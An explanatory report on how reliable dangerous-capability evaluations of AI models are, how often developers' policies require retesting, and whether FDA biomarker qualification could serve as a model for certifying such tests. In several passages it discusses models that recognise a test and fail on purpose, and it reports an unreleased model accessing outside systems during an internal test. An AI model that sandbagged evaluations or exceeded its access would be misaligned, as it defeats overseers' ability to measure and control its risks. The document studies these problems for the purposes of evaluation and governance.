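A finding of inability also depends on how many times the evaluator tried. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that the result leaves plausible, a 95% upper bound:

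p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 attempts, the bound is 5.8%. An evaluator who sees no successes in 50 attempts can't rule out that the model succeeds about once in 17 attempts. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a rough estimate of the bound.

If one attempt succeeds, the evaluator would need 473 attempts in total to keep the bound below 1%. An evaluator who plans for exactly 299 will often need more, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing no successes in 299 attempts. A success rate of 1% per attempt may still be unsafe, because someone who can try 100 times and can tell when an attempt has worked has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

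*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) develops tests for claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The evaluator fixes a threshold rate in advance, such as 1%, and concludes that the capability is absent only if the results would be sufficiently unlikely for a model that showed it at that rate or higher. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the tests to published evaluations, several widely cited findings of absence had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

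They also propose sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after each trial and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than fixed designs that allow for an occasional success, which need more than 299 trials. Sequential testing can't reduce the 299 itself, because a shorter run of failures would still be too likely if the true success rate were 1%.

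Testing for several capabilities at once requires more trials of each, since every test is another chance to declare a capability absent by mistake. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt standard corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, the permitted error rate for each test falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the evaluator needs 528 attempts without a success on each capability to conclude that the model's success rate is below 1%.

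These figures all assume independent attempts at tasks that represent the whole capability. We can learn a lot about one hacking problem from fifty attempts at it, but little about hacking in general. Muse Spark scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of realistic hacking scenarios, but Meta used only ten of them. Even if those ten were a random sample and the model had one try at each, the upper bound on its success rate would be 26%. More attempts would tighten the bound for the tested version and set-up, but they would not help if the model was deliberately failing or if better tools came out the following month.

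## Rules for when to evaluate again

AI companies and governments have started to write rules for when an evaluation result is too old to rely on. Most of these rules require a developer to rerun its tests on a new model, but very few require anyone to revalidate the tests themselves.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose safety policies deal with how often to evaluate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each taken a different approach.

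### Anthropic's changing intervals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had an unusually exact rule for when to evaluate again. The company would test for dangerous capabilities whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If this sixfold buffer was real, a model that passed could not reach that level through extra training before the next test, which was due at fourfold growth.

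Anthropic keeps a public log of the policy's revisions, which includes a review from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, the company had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. Some evaluations also left out basic elicitation methods, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers. The latest round of tests finished three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation. Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

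That is a good reason to allow more time for careful testing, but it doesn't keep the results current for longer, because models don't improve more slowly when they are harder to test.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and no longer uses a multiple of computing power. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies doing so. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

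Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly". This lets the company respond to gains that a measure of computing power would miss, but it makes breaches harder for outsiders to spot. Each report describes the situation up to 30 days before publication, so the latest full account may be seven months out of date just before the next report appears. The policy has changed faster than that, with five versions taking effect between February and July 2026.

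### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model normally gets a full assessment before its first external release. A later version needs another only if it is more capable in a way that could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. To check, the company looks at factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may run quick versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

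One rule is to compare the new version with the last fully assessed version, not just the one before it. This matters when releases are frequent. If each version could gain two points over its predecessor without triggering a full assessment, ten versions could gain 20 points without one. The comparison still requires benchmarks that can measure improvement, which saturated benchmarks can't.

Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below each dangerous level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach that level between assessments. Suppose a score of 80% on some test marks the dangerous level, new models gain three points a month, and assessments are six months apart. The alert threshold then has to be at or below

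80 − 6 × 3 = 62%

If progress doubles to six points a month, the company has to lower the threshold to 44% or assess models every three months. The framework provides for both responses but doesn't give figures like these. An alert threshold depends on a forecast of progress, and Anthropic could not confidently make one for its own buffer.

### OpenAI's deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold for which the company has no safeguards in place. Releasing a model's weights or letting customers train it further can be enough, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Smaller or compressed versions of a model that fell below the threshold usually need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant gain in capability.

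The framework also provides for revalidating the tests themselves. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model and uses "deep dives" to gather evidence on whether the results are correct. In a deep dive, experts may try to misuse the model, or an outside group may run a study in a biology laboratory. If the automated tests suggest that a model can't help novices with dangerous laboratory work, but novices who use it do much better at that work, something is wrong with the automated tests.

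OpenAI calls for "periodic" deep dives but sets no interval. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of senior staff, can request one when it wants more evidence, or recommend no further action if the automated scores stay below their warning levels. If an automated test starts to understate models' abilities, its low scores are therefore unlikely to prompt the deep dive that would reveal the problem.

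New evidence can also prompt a reassessment. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations and concluded that it did, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test.

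### The EU Code and its exceptions

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, such as help with large cyberattacks. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company applies the Code.

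OpenAI records each full risk assessment in a Model Report. It may also run lighter tests at trigger points, such as the release of an updated model, to find out whether the report needs updating. It will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Further post-training could do this, and so could a serious incident or a new way of using the model in OpenAI's products. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

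- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, which compares it with a reference model.

Each exception avoids some repetitive work but could let an outdated assessment stand. Better prompts and tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges this in the same document, where it treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. The second exception saves OpenAI from updating a report on a model it is about to surpass, but customers may keep using the older model for months. The third depends partly on quick benchmarks, on which the model should score no higher than the reference model. If both score near the maximum, the benchmarks could miss a large difference in capability.

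Regulators can't simply demand that developers repeat every test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that EU law obliges regulators to keep their demands in proportion to their aims. One inexpensive measure in OpenAI's framework could help. When the company accepts a risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. Unlike with a six-month deadline, evaluators would then know what to watch for, provided the conditions are specific enough.

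### Audits under US law

According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits covering catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress the same month, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. California's SB 813 sets up official approval for evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them.

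Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model should not carry over to an updated version without a new review. By that standard, a yearly audit is too infrequent for a developer that releases a model every two months, because only one release in six would be audited. A yearly interval makes more sense if the auditors examine the company's procedures, which usually change more slowly than its models.

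It also matters whether auditors examine the quality of the tests, because an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without asking whether the tests were valid. Anthropic's policy separates these tasks. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. A separate external review examines the reasoning in a Risk Report, and Anthropic wants those reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead. But the policy requires this review only in limited cases, such as when a report on a model capable of automating AI research has significant redactions.

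### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators also face software that changes after approval. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan and the results meet the agreed criteria.

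For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The plan could allow each update as long as the software finds at least as many tumours as before on a specified test, with no more false alarms. Using the software to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan.

An AI developer could write a similar plan for compressing a model, allowing accuracy on a set of tests to fall by no more than one percentage point. In El Kady and colleagues' experiments on social-bias tests, 8-bit compression would have met that condition in every case, and 4-bit compression would usually have failed it. With the limit set in advance, the developer would not have to argue afterwards about whether a change was "significant".

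Such a plan is less suitable for a major release of a general-purpose model, because too much may change for anyone to list the changes in advance. The plan also relies on the same tests for every update. If the questions leak, or the developer keeps adjusting the software until it passes, one bad update after another could gain approval.

### A simple model of the interval

Intervals of three, six and twelve months seem to have been chosen as round numbers rather than calculated. A simple inspection model shows what calculating an interval would require. Suppose an evaluation stops being valid at a rate of r per month, each month of relying on an invalid evaluation causes a loss of L, and a recheck costs c. Assume also that a recheck always finds the problem and the evaluator fixes it immediately.

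An evaluator who rechecks every T months spends c/T per month on checking. The chance of a failure in any one interval is about rT, and a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average. The expected loss is therefore rT × (T/2) × L per interval, or rLT/2 per month. The total monthly cost is

c/T + rLT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

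T = √(2c/(rL))

For example, if a recheck costs $200,000, the failure rate is 0.1 per month and the loss is $1 million per month, the best interval is √(400,000/100,000), or two months. Rechecking every three months instead raises the total cost by only about 8%, so the exact choice isn't critical. If the failure rate is four times as high, the best interval halves to one month.

The formula also gives the failure rate that would justify a given interval. With the same costs, rechecking every six months is best only if an evaluation stays valid for seven and a half years on average, and rechecking once a year only if it stays valid for 30.

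Longer intervals make more sense for expensive assessments. If a recheck costs $2 million and the failure rate is 0.1, the formula gives about six months, but it is less accurate for long intervals, and an exact calculation gives about eight. This is a reason to combine cheap, frequent checks with occasional expensive ones. The cheap checks must be able to reveal that an evaluation has failed, which a simple rerun often can't.

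All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured r. The case histories are a poor basis for estimating it. Many of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were faulty from the start, so the time until OpenAI dropped each benchmark largely measures how long it took someone to notice. Both benchmarks also became well known for failing, so they may not be typical. L is even harder to estimate for a dangerous capability, where the loss is a small chance of a catastrophe instead of a steady monthly sum.

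### Why releases matter more than the calendar

In the cost model, an evaluation is equally likely to fail in any month, but failures probably cluster around releases, when the AI model, its training data and its tools can all change at once. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and each release has a 30% chance of invalidating the evaluation, so the average failure rate is still 0.1 per month. An evaluator who rechecks before each release spends $200,000 every three months, or about $67,000 a month, and catches every failure. The two-month schedule costs about $200,000 a month in checking and losses combined.

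The advantage is smaller if some failures, such as those from leaks or unannounced updates, happen between releases. At a rate of 0.02 such failures per month, the formula gives an interval of about four and a half months for them alone. A reasonable rule under these assumptions would be to recheck at every major release, and after four or five months without one. Anthropic's policy similarly combines triggers with a schedule, although its reports are about the risks of models, and checking the tests is only part of that.

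### How laboratories learn their intervals

Calibration laboratories estimate how often instruments fail by testing them before adjusting them. When a set of scales comes in, the technician weighs a reference mass and records the result. If the scales are still accurate, the laboratory can extend the time until the next calibration. If they aren't, the laboratory shortens that time and works out which earlier measurements may be wrong. Over time, the intervals come to reflect how quickly the instruments drift.

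AI evaluators could keep similar records. Suppose they recheck ten evaluations after three months and find that three no longer support their claims. Three failures in 30 evaluation-months give an estimated r of 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.29. With the costs in the first example, the best interval between evaluations could be from a little over one month to about four and a half months. That range is wide, but it would rule out a yearly schedule.

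AI has nothing quite like a reference mass for checking a scale. An evaluator can keep a copy of an open model and retest it each time they run the evaluation. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test's software or grading has changed. But the old model's score would stay the same if the questions leaked into newer models' training data, so this check would miss one of the main ways an evaluation can fail.

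### Expiry dates and renewal

Gilda and Gilda's proposed expiry dates are guesses, much like the intervals in company policies. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, take a more general approach. They argue that evidence has to be current as well as reliable, and that a decision D is justified by evidence E only when

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Conf is how confident we can be, given the evidence, that the decision is right, and τ is the confidence the decision requires. τ is higher for decisions that could endanger people.

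Srivastava and Sah don't specify how confidence declines with time. If it starts at 95% and decays continuously at 10% per month, it is 0.95 × e^(−0.1t) after t months. A decision that requires 80% confidence then loses its support after about 1.7 months, and one that requires 50% loses it after about 6.4 months. The same score can therefore be too old for approving a medical product but recent enough for choosing a writing assistant, so a single expiry date won't suit every use.

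*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for AI agents in drug development that also makes renewal depend on use. Assessors first state what the agent will do, which data it may use and which decisions it will influence. They then assess how independently it acts, whether people can reverse its actions, how easily they can trace what it did, and how it could affect patients. The resulting risk profile determines which events require revalidation. It covers everything the agent could do if its controls failed, including through its passwords and network connections. A company that gave an agent access to another database might therefore have to revalidate it even if the underlying model stayed the same. Burugupalli and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether different assessors using the framework would reach the same results.

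*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes a certificate that states the uncertainty in a score combining accuracy, robustness and explainability. It extends Sokolov's earlier idea of a calibration certificate that expires. In simulations, the paper's 95% intervals contained the true score 94% to 97% of the time, compared with anywhere from 80% to nearly 100% for intervals that wrongly treated the errors in the three measures as independent. But even a correct interval covers only the uncertainty on the day of the test, not later changes to the system, so the certificate would still need an expiry date or a list of events that end it.

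### When there is no time to retest

The main practical objection to all these rules is that developers release models too quickly for full retesting. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Outside evaluators have even less time. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have given these evaluators extremely short deadlines. If a full assessment takes six weeks and a company releases a model every four, the results for each model arrive two weeks after its successor. Hiring more evaluators would let the company assess several models at once, but each result would still be late.

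OpenAI relies mainly on automated tests. They save time but make the company more dependent on the tests being valid, and the deep dives that check their validity are slow. Retesting only the parts of an argument that an update affects also saves time, though a major release affects most of them.

A developer can also act cautiously before the evidence is complete. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk rather than rely on that judgment alone. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This approach works for dangerous capabilities because wrongly assuming danger only leads to unnecessary safeguards. It does not help a hospital that needs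 to know whether a new model's medical advice is accurate. The hospital would have to keep using the old version, if the provider still offers it, or limit what the new one may do until the tests are finished.

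## Whether evaluations can be formally qualified for a stated use

Rules about when to retest leave open who decides that a test is good enough to rely on. Medical regulators make such decisions through qualification, and the closest precedent for AI is the FDA's programme for biomarkers. Biomarkers are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as blood pressure or the level of a protein in the blood. Drug companies use them in clinical trials to choose patients, watch for side effects and see whether a drug is working.

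### How the FDA qualifies a biomarker

The FDA started the programme in 2007. The 21st Century Cures Act gave it a firmer legal basis in December 2016 by adding section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018) explains that, under this section, any company can rely on a qualified biomarker for any drug, within the biomarker's context of use, without having to prove its worth again.

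An applicant goes through three stages:

1. In a letter of intent, the applicant explains why drug developers need the biomarker, how to measure it and what its context of use would be.
2. In a qualification plan, the applicant sets out the evidence it will collect.
3. In a full qualification package, the applicant submits that evidence, and the FDA decides.

A biomarker's context of use consists of its category, such as "diagnostic" or "safety", and its proposed use. The proposed use covers the purpose, the stage of drug development, the patients or laboratory animals involved and, where it matters, how the drug works. FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI) Outline of suggested Content Elements* (2026) limits the context-of-use statement to 500 characters and calls for a diagram of the decision, including any cut-off scores.

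One of the outline's examples is GLDH, an enzyme in the blood that can reveal liver damage. It is meant to be used alongside standard liver tests when muscle damage has raised a trial participant's results and doctors need to know whether the drug has also harmed the liver. According to the statement, nobody has studied GLDH in people who already have liver disease.

Applicants need two kinds of evidence. Analytical validation shows that a test measures the biomarker accurately and consistently. Clinical validation shows that the biomarker is related to something that matters, such as how long patients survive. AI evaluations need both kinds too, because a benchmark could give a model the same score every time even if that score is unrelated to how the model performs in real work.

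The amount of evidence needed depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a safety biomarker misses early signs of poisoning, trial participants may suffer serious harm. If it gives a false alarm, a company may abandon a useful drug. The FDA can accept weaker evidence when the benefits far outweigh these risks, or when other measures, such as continuing the usual safety checks, limit the damage. Its 2018 draft sets no numerical standard for how closely a biomarker must track the outcome.

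### Eleven biomarkers in nineteen years

The programme has been slow. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) counted 61 biomarker projects the FDA had accepted by July 2025. Only eight had led to qualification, seven of them before the 2016 law. The table shows how far the projects had got. The targets come from *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025).

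| Stage | FDA's target for its review | Median review time | Projects at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | 3 months | 6 months | 30 |
| Qualification plan | 6 months | 14 months | 18 |
| Full qualification package | 10 months | No data | 8 |

The other five projects were moving over from the older process. Applicants took a median of 32 months to write their qualification plans. Adding this to the two review times gives 52 months, or more than four years, before the FDA accepts the plan. The total is rough because the medians come from different groups of projects.

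The FDA qualified three more biomarkers in November and December 2025, its first since 2018, according to AgencyIQ. That brought the total to 11, with another 63 projects in development on January 1 (FDA, 2026). *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026) reported that the total was still 11 at the end of July. A separate programme for novel kinds of tools had 27 projects in development and had not yet qualified any.

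Companies don't always use a tool after the FDA has qualified it. Yang and colleagues studied a parallel programme for measures of how patients feel and function, most of them questionnaires. By October 2024 the FDA had qualified 7 of 86, after six years on average. The FDA had used only three of the seven in judging a drug, and never as a trial's main measure of success. The most successful, a questionnaire about heart failure, had supported several drug applications before the FDA qualified it in 2020.

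So a measure can be useful without being formally qualified. Most new biomarkers reach the FDA as part of an application for one drug, and the company justifies using the biomarker for that drug only. AI developers do much the same today when they use their own tests to support claims about their own models. Qualification is worth the extra effort mainly when many organisations will use the same test for the same decision.

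Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) gives several reasons why so few companies apply to have a biomarker qualified. The applicant pays for evidence that its competitors can use. Companies also can't be sure that the officials reviewing a particular drug will accept a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. And the decision is all or nothing, although evidence usually builds over years.

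Friends of Cancer Research, whose working group included several drug companies, wants four tiers of recognition instead. A biomarker could reach the lowest tier once its developers showed that they could measure it reliably, and the highest once it was ready for general use in its stated context. Congress would have to change section 507 first.

The problem of who pays would probably be worse in AI. A developer that paid to validate a test of hacking ability would help its rivals as much as itself, and the test might then delay its own next release. In Europe, groups of companies and researchers share much of the work of validating biomarkers. Hendrikse, Llinares Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*, found that consortia and foundations had started 41 of the European Medicines Agency's 77 biomarker procedures between 2008 and 2020. Nine of the 77 ended in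 qualification. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring AI companies to pay into a fund, part of which would go to methods that any evaluator could use.

The FDA also qualifies tools for developing medical devices. Friends of Cancer Research considers those decisions a good example to follow because the FDA often states exactly what role a tool may play, such as serving as a trial's primary or secondary measure of success. By contrast, the FDA qualified all seven patient measures only for "exploratory use". A body that qualified an AI evaluation would have to state just as clearly whether a good result is enough to justify releasing a model or is only one piece of evidence.

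### Common faults in applications

The FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (January 2026) lists ten common faults. Four concern scope: applicants try to cover many groups of patients, propose several contexts of use in one application, leave out the patients, or describe the disease too loosely.

Another three faults concern purpose. Some applicants want to guide patient treatment instead of drug development, some want a tool for a company's internal decisions, and some want to explore a biomarker without saying how a regulator would use the results. The remaining faults are a missing scientific rationale, no advantage over existing tools, and a statement in the wrong format.

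Claims about AI benchmarks often have the same faults. SWE-bench Verified, for example, served both to rank coding models and to inform OpenAI's judgments about risk, and these contexts of use need different evidence. The FDA's objection to internal decisions would be harder to apply to AI, since the developer usually decides whether to release a model. A scheme for AI would have to cover companies' decisions, at least until regulators make more of them.

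### A sample context of use

Suppose an evaluator has written 100 private hacking tasks and wants a recognised body to qualify them as a test for ruling out a defined level of cyber ability. The statement below fits within the FDA's 500-character limit, and all its numbers are invented.

> This rule-out test of cyber capability helps decide whether a developer may release a language model without extra safeguards. A score below 20% indicates that the model, acting alone, would take over a small company's network in under 1% of attempts. The test covers text-based models with refusal training removed, using the listed tools and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It should be used together with testing by human experts. It has not been studied in teams of agents. Its qualification expires after six months.

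The evaluator tests a version without refusal training, as Meta did with Muse Spark. The statement limits tools and tokens because more of either can raise a score. If customers will be able to use 500 million tokens, the statement doesn't cover the release.

The FDA would also want a decision diagram, which could be short. If the model scores 20% or more, the developer treats it as having the ability and adds safeguards. If it scores less, human experts try to get it to take over a practice network, and the developer may leave out the safeguards only if the experts also fail.

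A cautious body might first qualify an evaluation for a less demanding use. The FDA suggests that an applicant who lacks evidence for a demanding use can first qualify a biomarker for a limited one, such as choosing a dose, and later extend the qualification to judging whether a drug works. The hacking test could first be used to decide which models the experts should examine first. A mistake would then change the order of their work without putting a dangerous model on the market.

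### Repeatability and agreement between scorers

The evaluator first has to show that the test gives nearly the same result each time. Suppose a model fails the test if it scores above 20%, and it has a 25% chance of solving each task. On 100 tasks, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.3 points, so about one run in ten will score below 20% by chance. Averaging four runs reduces this chance to about 1%. Real runs should vary less, because a model will solve some tasks every time and others never.

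The evaluator would also have to repeat the test on other machines and in other laboratories. The FDA asks applicants to record batch numbers and software versions, in case a change in materials alters the results. An evaluator testing an AI agent would similarly record the exact versions of the agent's tools and of the computers it attacks.

If people or language models judge the attempts, the evaluator needs to know how often they agree, and a simple percentage can mislead. Suppose two scorers each mark 10% of attempts as successful. Even if they marked attempts at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, the usual correction for chance gives

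(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. These two scorers would have to agree on more than 96% of attempts to reach it.

Few evaluations of AI agents could show this today. Caban surveyed 55 papers on the subject and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers for prominence and variety, so the share could differ in the whole field.

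A program that checks whether an agent has reached a secret file scores consistently, but its scores can be consistently wrong. Caban cites a benchmark on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample.

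### Predicting an outside outcome

The next step is the equivalent of clinical validation. Security professionals who had no part in writing the test could build practice networks like those of small companies. The evaluator would then run many models on the test and the networks. The FDA gives most weight to studies designed in advance for this purpose, and it wants results from several independent sources. The evaluator should therefore fix the 20% cut-off before seeing the results, or choose it on one group of models and check it on another.

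A strong correlation between the two sets of results would not be enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a test can rule out a danger only if success on the test is necessary for success at the dangerous task. A model that is poor at technical attacks but good at tricking employees into revealing their passwords could fail all 100 tasks and still take over a network.

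The evaluator should therefore look closely at the models that score below 20%. If the evaluator tests 30 of them on a practice network and none gets in, the 95% upper bound on the share of such models that could get in is still about 10%. That bound is optimistic because it treats the models as independent, while several may come from the same developer and share the same weaknesses.

### Catching models known to have the ability

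The most direct check is whether the test catches models that can take over a network. Researchers could train some models on hacking until they succeed on practice networks, and mix them with models that lack the ability. The evaluator would test them all without knowing which is which. Researchers should also train a few of the capable models to hide their skill, because a model in a real evaluation might recognise the test and fail on purpose.

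Suppose the test catches 18 of 20 capable models, which is 90%. With so few models, the true detection rate p could be quite different. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of p at which catching 18 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025

This gives p = 0.68 for the lower end. The upper end is 0.99, the value at which the test would catch 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The test might therefore miss anywhere from one capable model in a hundred to nearly one in three. It would have to catch 36 out of 36 to push the lower end above 90%.

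The evaluator also needs to measure the rate of false alarms, which requires models known to lack the ability. Finding these models takes a lot of testing. Showing that one model succeeds in under 1% of attempts takes about 300 attempts without a success.

Suppose the test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and 30 of the next 100 models have the ability. A test that catches 90% misses 3 of the 30 and clears 63 of the other 70. Of the 66 models that pass, 3 (about 5%) are dangerous. If the test really catches only 68%, then 13% of the models that pass are dangerous.

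Now suppose models improve, and a year later 60 out of 100 have the ability. The test still catches 90% of those 60, but it misses 6 and correctly clears 36 of the others, so 14% of the models that pass are dangerous. The test is as accurate as before, but a pass is much less reassuring. A qualification for ruling out an ability should therefore expire as that ability becomes common, even if nobody has leaked or gamed the test.

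Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used models with known properties to validate a test of emotional support in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*. Human raters disagree too much on this subject to supply right answers. The researchers predicted how the test would rank synthetic models with known traits, and 13 of 16 predictions were correct. If the predictions were independent, the 95% interval for the share correct would be 54% to 96%. The test also reproduced a known order of ability among models from periods 17 months apart. Huang and colleagues say these checks don't replace a study with human raters. A hacking test has the advantage that raters can agree on whether a model got into the network.

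### Objections and replies

Some harms are so rare that nobody can check a test against them. If there has never been a catastrophic cyberattack, we can't count how many models that passed the test went on to cause one. The FDA deals with a milder version of this problem. Doctors usually detect kidney damage from drugs by measuring creatinine in the blood, which misses some cases and gives false alarms in others. When the standard measure is this poor, the FDA considers all the available evidence on a new biomarker instead of requiring it to agree with that measure.

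A body for AI could do the same, and it could limit qualification to observable outcomes, such as taking over a practice network. Linking those outcomes to a real catastrophe would require a separate argument. Barnett and Thiergart think such an argument may be possible for criminals who misuse a model, because experts can work out what criminals would try. They see no good way to make the argument for an AI system acting on its own, because it might find methods that no person had considered.

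A more practical objection is that, at the FDA's pace, a test would be useless long before it was qualified. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, while a biomarker would not be past the second stage of FDA qualification after 52. However, the body would qualify the test for a type of model, so a new release of that type would need only a test run, not a new qualification.

The body could also grant provisional status based on evidence about repeatability and scoring, which evaluators can collect in weeks. It could limit that status to low-risk uses while the slower studies continue. The status would expire on a set date unless the owner showed that the evidence still held.

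The owner would still have to replace tasks that leak. The FDA treats a biomarker as separate from the method of measuring it. Friends of Cancer Research argues that a laboratory with a new method should have to show that the method measures the biomarker reliably, but not prove again that the biomarker is related to patients' health. Similarly, the owner of a hacking test could show that new tasks are as repeatable and as difficult as the old ones, and continue to use the existing results from the practice networks. The owner and the body could agree on these checks in advance, as the FDA does with makers of medical software. This would save a lot of time, provided the new tasks test the same skills.

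A third objection is that models built for validation may not resemble ordinary ones. A model trained to hack may show its skill openly, while one that picked up the skill in general training may show it only with the right prompts. The 90% would then be too high, and the interval of 68% to 99% would not include this error because it covers only chance. Having several teams build the models in different ways would help. The evaluator could also add ordinary models that turned out to have the ability, such as OpenAI's Astra, which the company judged to have reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The body could also exclude unstudied types of model, such as those with a new architecture.

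Qualification would also give developers a stronger reason to game the test. On a rule-out test, they would want a low score rather than the usual high one. A developer could train a model to fail tasks like these while it kept most of its hacking skill, or make little effort to elicit that skill. Keeping the tasks private makes the targeted training harder, and the evaluator can do the elicitation itself. The human experts also help, because a developer can't easily predict what they will try. If the experts keep succeeding with models that passed the test, the body should withdraw its approval.

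The last objection is that people will trust a qualified test too much, and the European record gives this some support. The European Medicines Agency qualified the combination of a low level of one protein and a high level of another for choosing patients for Alzheimer's trials. Hendrikse and colleagues found 28 trials that used these proteins to select patients, but only six used the qualified combination. Thirteen used a ratio involving the proteins, which the agency had discussed but not qualified.

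The agency was partly responsible, because it never said what counted as "low" or "high". But people also ignored clear conditions. The agency qualified kidney volume as a predictor of kidney decline in combination with other facts, such as the patient's age, and none of eight trials used it that way. Four began before the decision, so their researchers could not have known about it.

A body for AI could avoid the first mistake by putting the cut-off in the statement. It could reduce the second by requiring anyone who reports a pass to print the limits next to it. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for independent evaluations, with a public summary of the result, the conditions in which it applies and its limitations. A company could still advertise a pass as proof that its model is safe, so the body would need the power to stop this.

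### Who could qualify an evaluation

No organisation yet formally qualifies AI evaluations for a stated use, as the FDA does for biomarkers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, there are no standards or institutions for establishing the validity of evaluation methods. Some parts of such a system have begun to appear.

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, with outside experts checking the justifications. The list would include the assumptions that the developer has considered all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. If a developer can't justify its assumptions, the regulator could stop it from continuing. An application for qualification would contain much the same list.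 However, Barnett and Thiergart would have each developer justify the assumptions for its own models, while qualification would settle them once for everyone who uses the test.

Official guidance so far concerns good practice. NIST's January draft guide to benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, describes voluntary practices and was open for comment until March 31, 2026. The International Network's guidance builds on that draft and still links to it as the initial version.

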